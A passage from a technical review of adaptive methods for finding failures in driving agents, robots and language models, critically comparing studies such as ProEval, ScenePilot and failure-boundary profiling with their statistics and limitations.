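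The baselines were random testing, Waymo's method and an older method that clusters predicted worst cases. On nuPlan, with 20 initial and 150 chosen tests, about 32% of the new method's tests were failures, compared with 27% for Waymo's method and 21% to 23% for random testing. The gain is useful but well short of the "up to 2x" in the paper's abstract. Waymo's method more likely did worse because of the 384 inputs than because of the number of tests. The paper attributes the weaker result to Gaussian processes scaling badly to 170 tests, but they routinely handle several hundred.

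On the real robot, each method ran 10 initial tests and 20 chosen tests, with only two repetitions. The share of failures was 0.6 for the new method and 0.5 for Waymo's method. For the most severe failures, the shares were 0.2 and 0.0, respectively. With so few tests, these differences are only suggestive.

Removing the coverage score had different effects on different tasks. On nuPlan, the reduced method chose more dangerous scenarios on average but kept returning to the same failures, and it found fewer of them. On the robot arm, where each test only succeeds or fails, it did no better than random testing because it depended on the failures in the first batch. On KITTI it found more failures but covered less ground:

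| Version, on KITTI | Share of moderate or worse failures | Share of severe failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| No coverage score | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| No coverage score or grouping | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Coverage score only | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| No proxy | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

The coverage score increases the variety of failures found but sometimes reduces their number. Coverage here means the average distance between the failures found, which can be high even if they form two tight clusters far apart. The shares of severe failures are too small to rank the versions.

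The proxy helped on KITTI, where its correlation with the surrogate's predictions was about 0.5. On nuPlan, the correlation was about 0.15 in failure regions, and the method found slightly more failures without the proxy (35% versus 32%), though its coverage was slightly lower. A team can estimate this correlation from a few paired tests before it commits to a proxy.

### Failure-boundary profiles

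Bulat and colleagues (November 2026) gave up variety to measure one change in behaviour precisely. Each of their scenario families varies one quantity and holds the rest of the scene constant. In one family, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows from 3.64 m to zero over 12 steps. Each driving agent faces every width three times.

For each agent they estimate two curves. Commitment is how likely the agent is to try to get through at a given width, and competence is how likely it is to succeed without touching anything. They fit an S-shaped curve to each and report where it crosses one half. Every variant also has a label, passable or blocked, which they derive from its measured geometry. This gives a summary score,

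$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\big].$$

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that never stops and passes every open gap cleanly. The table shows corridor results for six of the seven agents, with decision accuracy averaged over this family and two with oncoming traffic. The expert is a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data.

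| Agent | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score when blocked | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | none, always attempts | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
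| BridgeDrive | none, always attempts | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

The usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. SimLingo hit the parked cars in every blocked run and still got the highest score, because it got further along the route. A single failure boundary would also have failed to distinguish TFv6, which stops at about the width where it can no longer pass, from BridgeDrive, which drives on and in one case pushed a parked car 55 m.

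The same method revealed a side effect of further training a warehouse robot. The original policy stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps between stacks of cartons, but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at open gaps. After further training on other obstacles, it passed cleanly in all 35 open runs but drove into the stacks in all 15 blocked runs. Its decision accuracy over three families rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so the training would have looked like an improvement from this summary score alone.

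This work does not use adaptive selection. The software can space variants more closely where the geometry suggests a transition, but it does so before any agent has run. All agents are then tested on the same fixed list, which makes them easy to compare. However, the seven driving agents took about 220 hours on one graphics processor, and many runs were far from any boundary. With three runs per width, the 95% interval for TFv6's commitment boundary is 2.59 m to 3.06 m. Bulat and colleagues say that more runs near each boundary would help, and a boundary-focused criterion would select such runs.

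The search would also need some exploration, because the behaviour can change more than once. When a vending machine and two bins stood at the roadside, TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, starting with the variants where nothing blocked its lane. It passed cleanly in every run only where the objects intruded furthest. Bisection would have given a misleading answer in this case because it assumes a single change.

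### Avoidable and unavoidable failure

A failure boundary shows where the current system fails. A different boundary separates failures that a better system could have avoided from those that no system could. In the braking test at 20 m/s, the car covers 20 m of its 45 m stopping distance before it starts to brake, so with an instant reaction it would need only 25 m. A collision with an obstacle detected at 35 m is therefore a fault of the system, while at 15 m even an instant reaction would not prevent the collision. Tests of this car can locate only the boundary at 45 m, because the car collides with obstacles detected on either side of 25 m.

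The failure probability counts both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. When detection distances are distributed around a mean of 76 m, fewer than one collision in 5,000 happens at a detection distance below 25 m, so nearly all collisions are avoidable. The share of unavoidable collisions may be much larger if the search for failures can also control the other vehicles, because the easiest way to cause a crash is to create a situation in which the tested vehicle cannot avoid one.

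To prevent this, Ruan, Wang and colleagues designed a scenario generator in *ScenePilot* (2026). It targets what they call the boundary band, scenarios in which the current system crashes although a collision is physically avoidable. In the braking example, that is the range from 25 m to 45 m. They start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for safe distances, and remove its safety allowances by assuming instant reactions and maximum braking. They then allow for steering. A car one second from impact can move 3 m to the side in that time by accelerating sideways at 6 m/s², which may be enough to miss the obstacle. The result is a feasibility score for each moment of a scenario, and a negative score means that neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision.

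ScenePilot trains the other vehicles with reinforcement learning and has no acquisition function. This training requires many simulations that each need little compute. A second network learns to predict how close the tested car is to crashing. While the scenario is comfortably solvable, training pushes the other vehicles towards higher risk. When the feasibility score falls below a threshold, or is about to, training pushes them back towards solvable situations. The threshold changes during training so that the scenarios cover the whole band.

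On eight types of traffic situation, the generated scenarios made three simple driving controllers crash in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the next best generator, ChatScene. These controllers receive only four numbers, such as their speed and whether a vehicle is in front. There were also fewer moments before the crashes when a crash was already physically unavoidable, leaving out the last 0.8 s because every crash becomes unavoidable eventually. In left turns across traffic, scenarios generated against CARLA's built-in autopilot made it crash in 11% of runs and made a more capable camera-and-laser system crash in 16%.

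Retraining provides the best evidence that most of the crashes were avoidable. After one controller trained on ScenePilot's scenarios, its collision rate on new routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on ChatScene's scenarios reduced the rate to 13.4%. ScenePilot's advantage came mainly from lane changes and left turns, and ScenePilot did worse than ChatScene on the two scenario types with obstacles in the road.

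The feasibility score depends on the assumed limits for braking and steering. It also covers only two vehicles at a time, so a swerve that would lead into a third vehicle may still count as possible.

Another way to judge whether a failure was avoidable is to check whether a strong reference driver avoids it, but results from Bulat and colleagues show that this check can mislead. In one family of scenarios, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 m for a car 1.84 m wide. The expert reference driver hit it in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20. The check is therefore conclusive only when the reference driver succeeds, though one success is enough. Bulat and colleagues' "blocked" label doesn't mean that a collision is unavoidable either, because the agent can always stop.

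The real four-legged robot in the paired-systems study is a less obvious case. The researchers enclosed the test area with cardboard boxes and counted a test as a failure if the robot's speed differed too much from the commanded speed. At high commanded speeds, the robot reached a box, its obstacle avoidance stopped it, and it failed the test. No controller could have followed those commands without hitting the boxes, so some of the failures the method found depended on the size of the test area.

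## Adaptive test selection for language models

A prompt, the text that a language model responds to, has no quantity comparable to the width of the gap between parked cars, which Bulat and colleagues could narrow in 12 steps. Two maths questions may differ in their names, numbers and phrasing, and nobody knows in advance which difference will make a model fail.

### Distance and boundaries for text

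A Gaussian process needs distances between inputs, which for text usually come from embeddings of the prompts. The choice of embedding network therefore affects the results. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, estimated a model's failure rate on yes/no questions from 50 tests, using four embedding networks in turn. The error ranged from 4.3 to 9.0 percentage points. They link lower errors to longer embeddings, but two networks with embeddings of the same length (3,072 numbers) gave errors of 4.3 and 6.5 points.

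Prompts with similar wording may also fail for different reasons. *ProbeLLM* (2026) therefore embeds each failed prompt together with information about the model's error, which places failures with a similar pattern closer together. This helps sort failures after testing, but it can't guide the choice of an untested prompt, because nobody has seen the error yet.

Candidates often come from a fixed list of questions with known answers. No question lies halfway between two others, so a tester can't bisect, and the list may contain nothing near the predicted boundary. An advantage of a fixed list is that other models have often already answered the same questions.

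A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. The failure boundary is then where the chance of failure crosses a threshold, such as 1% per run, as in Castro and Nowak's analysis of random outcomes. In an embedding space this boundary is a surface, but most points on it correspond to no prompt that anyone has written.

The input space can instead consist of the blanks in a prompt template. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) used a template that asks how many of a juggler's balls are blue. About 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, and the model performed well on most other fractions. The failure boundary here is little more than a list of failing values, so a smooth kernel based on the size of the fraction would wrongly predict failures at 1/4 and 3/10 as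 well.

This may be why none of the three main studies below refines a boundary. They either explore or look for prompts that are likely to fail.

### How ProEval learns from other models

Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, give each failure a score of 1 and each pass a score of 0, and predict the scores with a Gaussian process. Instead of starting with a generic kernel, they compute the mean and the covariances from the results of $N$ earlier models. If $y_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on question $j$, then

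$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{ij}, \qquad k(j,l) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{ij}-m_j)(y_{il}-m_l).$$

Suppose two of four earlier models failed question A, and the same two failed question B. The other two failed question C. A new model's predicted failure rate starts at 0.5 for all three questions. If the new model fails A, and the noise variance is 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.88 for B and falls to 0.12 for C. The method uses no embedding because it treats two questions as similar if the same models fail them.

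The formula cannot predict a failure on a question that every earlier model passed, because that question's mean, variance and covariances are all zero. The surrogate predicts with zero uncertainty that the new model will pass too, and even observing a failure on that question would not change the prediction.

When no earlier results exist for the same questions, ProEval uses embeddings with a Matérn kernel. It either uses the embeddings raw or first adjusts them with a small network trained on results from other benchmarks.

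ProEval has separate acquisition functions for its two goals. To estimate the failure rate, it averages the predictions over all $M$ questions and picks the test that most reduces the variance of this average. With $c$ for the current covariance and $\tau$ for the noise, as before, the reduction is

$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c(x_j,x)\right)^2}{\sigma^2(x)+\tau^2}.$$

This rule is a form of exploration that favours questions whose results are informative about many others, whereas variance sampling often picks an unusual question. Neither method uses the measured scores.

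To find failures, ProEval sets a failure threshold $\lambda$, considers only the questions where $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x) \ge \lambda$ and picks the one with the largest $\sigma^2(x)$. It therefore samples the least certain part of the predicted failure region, without giving extra weight to questions close to the boundary.

### Most of the saving comes from the surrogate

The estimation experiments covered 16 models and nine benchmarks, on topics including maths, legal questions and safety labels. Each estimate used 1% of the benchmark, or 7 to 20 questions. The baselines were random sampling and four versions of active testing, which draws likely failures more often and corrects the estimate with importance weights.

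Huang and colleagues also ran each surrogate with randomly chosen questions, so we can separate the effect of the acquisition function from that of the surrogate. The middle columns of the table give the error in percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the nine benchmarks. The last column compares the two ways of choosing questions over all 140 model-benchmark pairs, leaving out ties.

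| Surrogate | Error with random questions | Error with chosen questions | Pairs where choosing was better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 6.7 | – | – |
| Raw embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 | 80 / 59 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 | 84 / 53 |
| Other models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 | 95 / 36 |

Using other models' scores in the surrogate cut the error from 6.7 to 2.7 points. Choosing the questions with the acquisition function then cut it to 1.5.

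With raw embeddings, the acquisition function apparently did no better than random selection. It had the lower error in 57% of the pairs, but each result for chosen questions comes from a single run, while the result for random questions is an average over five. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a single absolute error is below its average about 57% of the time, so two equally good rules would produce the same score.

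ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than the baselines to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate, and often needed only one or two. These figures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks and exclude the thousands of earlier results that the surrogate learned from. They also count tests only until the error first fell below one point, which a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't detect.

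Estimates based on earlier models' scores can be badly wrong when the new model is unlike them. For the small model Gemma 3 12B on grade-school maths, such an estimate was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for plain random sampling. Part of the reason is probably that a weak model fails many questions that stronger models all pass.

Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by grouping models that make similar errors on other benchmarks. They learn only from models in the new model's group, and give no estimate if the group has fewer than three. In 78 trials, they withheld 17 estimates under this rule, and the average error fell from 3.9 to 2.7 points. However, using all the other models gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78 trials, including those 17. The grouping therefore seems to add little on average, though withholding an estimate is still sensible when a model is clearly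 unusual.

The surrogate can also be another language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) built one with little compute by putting example results in its prompt, and found that they didn't need to update it during testing. The choice of acquisition function still matters with such surrogates. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports that rules based on entropy and on an upper confidence bound did significantly worse than random sampling. A rule based on cross-entropy, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities, cut the error by 39.6%.

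### Selecting and writing questions that fail

For failure discovery, Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning and on grade-school maths. They either selected existing questions or had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, write new ones. In the guided versions, they gave Gemini 3 Pro questions that ProEval had selected as likely failures. One version also assigned a topic, to prevent repeated variations on the same problem. The table shows the share of 100 tests that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, averaged over ten runs with raw embeddings.

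| Questions | Yes/no reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Existing, random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing, selected by ProEval | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New, no examples | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New, random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New, examples selected by ProEval | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New, selected examples and assigned topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Selection works here, because random examples did not help the writer. Assigning a topic had mixed results. On the yes/no questions, a writer given a topic found fewer failures than one with no guidance.

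All the baselines choose questions at random, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the acquisition function helps. Picking the questions with the highest predicted chance of failure might do just as well, and so might the straddle heuristic.

Gemini 3 Pro, which writes the new questions, also writes their answer key. The researchers checked 80 questions by hand and found that 90% of its answers were correct. On five of the eight questions with a wrong answer key, the tested model made the same mistake and so passed. The researchers therefore argue that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

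But some questions have no right answer. In one of the published failures, the model must find Quinton's age given that Peter is 40. The question's two conditions give Quinton different ages, 25.5 and about 13.3, so a "failure" on it is not evidence about the model's arithmetic.

### Estimating very rare failures from templates

A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time, yet both look nearly perfect on an ordinary benchmark. Kim and colleagues tried to measure such differences with nine maths templates, each with about 100,000 versions. Their method, called the cross-entropy method, has no surrogate model. It learns which values to put in the blanks:

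1. Draw a batch of versions, at first with all values equally likely, and run them.
2. For each blank, compute how often each value appears among the failures, using importance weights to correct for the way the versions were drawn.
3. Move the probabilities for that blank a tenth of the way towards these shares, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix in some uniform draws, between 10% and 50%, and estimate the failure probability with importance weights.

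This method samples inside failure regions and explores through its uniform draws. It suits failures that depend on a few values. For example, on one template about harvesting fruit, nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the product 35 × 43. The two blanks had 9 and 60 possible values, so uniform sampling would produce this pair once in 540 draws on average. Ten rounds can move $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of each blank's probability to the bad value. The pair then appears in about 40% of the final draws, even though 10% of them are uniform.

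On this template, the method needed 156 times fewer prompts than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. This was by far the largest saving among the 17 combinations of model and template. With 10% uniform draws and the largest number of answers per prompt, the second-largest saving was a factor of 17, the median was 4.6, and at least one combination showed no saving. Using 50% uniform draws usually changed the result little, but it reduced the largest saving to a factor of 83.

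The savings also depend on what counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues asked each question several times and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong. On the fruit template, the saving was a factor of 156 with 16 answers per question, 2.8 with 8 and almost nothing with 4. Repeated answers filter out occasional slips, and the measured failure rate fell from 0.87% with 4 answers to 0.095% with 16. The consistent errors that remain are easier to target, but someone who asks the question once also encounters the slips. The researchers also count a prompt as one inference however many answers it needs, so the actual number of model runs is up to 24 times the reported number.

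The researchers also chose their batch sizes with hindsight. They tried many and reported only those whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true failure rate in 98 to 100 of 100 repetitions. They knew the true rate because they had already run every version of each template. A team with a new model would have to pick a batch size without this check.

Finding the first failure is also difficult. The probabilities stay uniform until one turns up, and at a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 prompts have a 90% chance of finding none. The study left out nine of its 27 combinations of model and template because it had seen no failures on them. The lowest failure rate it measured was about 0.017%, which is between three and four nines of reliability and short of the "five nines" in the title.

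The only comparison was with uniform sampling. A boundary-focused criterion would be hard to apply to an isolated value such as 2/7, but a surrogate model with a kernel suited to categories might find a pair like 35 × 43 with fewer prompts.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

When results vary between runs, a tester has to decide whether to try a new prompt or repeat an old one. To estimate the average failure rate, new prompts are better. With a budget of $B$ runs and $r$ runs on each randomly chosen prompt, the variance of the estimate is

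$$\frac{rV + W}{B},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the failure probability between prompts and $W$ is the average variance of a single run on a given prompt. This is smallest when $r = 1$. Finding out which prompts can fail is a different matter. A prompt that fails 5% of the time passes five runs in a row with probability 0.77.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied this second problem with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark that checks how models respond to requests that laws or company policies prohibit. They ran every prompt five times on two small models, then trained a classifier on the results to predict failure from a prompt's embedding and simple text features, such as length and readability. They used the classifier to rank the prompts that had not failed yet. To score the ranking, they ran every prompt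 another 150 times and counted a "hidden failure" when a prompt with no failures in the first five runs failed at least once in the next 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that failed, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of responses that failed, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
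| Hidden failures | 790 | 214 |
| Hidden failures in the top tenth of the ranking | 201 (25.4%) | 40 (18.7%) |

The average failure rate hardly changed with more runs, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled or tripled. A random tenth of the prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures, so the ranking did 2.5 and 1.9 times as well as random choice. Much simpler rules did nearly as well, and ranking prompts by their similarity to the five most similar known failures gave factors of 2.4 and 1.7.

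All of these rankings put the prompts most likely to fail first, without accounting for how uncertain each prediction is. Broadwater and Broadwater did not compare them with rules for exploring or refining a boundary. For Qwen, 589 of the 790 hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking, and a prompt that fails for a new reason is likely to fall outside it too.

Giving 15 runs to every prompt, which takes as many runs as giving 150 to a tenth of them, might also have found more failures. Fifteen runs have a 26% chance of exposing a prompt that fails 2% of the time, about the same as the ranking's 25.4% for Qwen. Spreading the runs evenly is therefore better if most hidden failures are more common than that, and worse if most are rarer. The study doesn't compare the two approaches, though its 150 runs per prompt provide the data to do so.

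Errors in the scoring matter more as the number of runs grows. A language model judged every response and agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200. The human found about a fifth of the responses it marked as failures to be acceptable. A single false alarm in 150 runs is enough for a reliable prompt to be counted as a hidden failure, so some of the 790 may not be failures.
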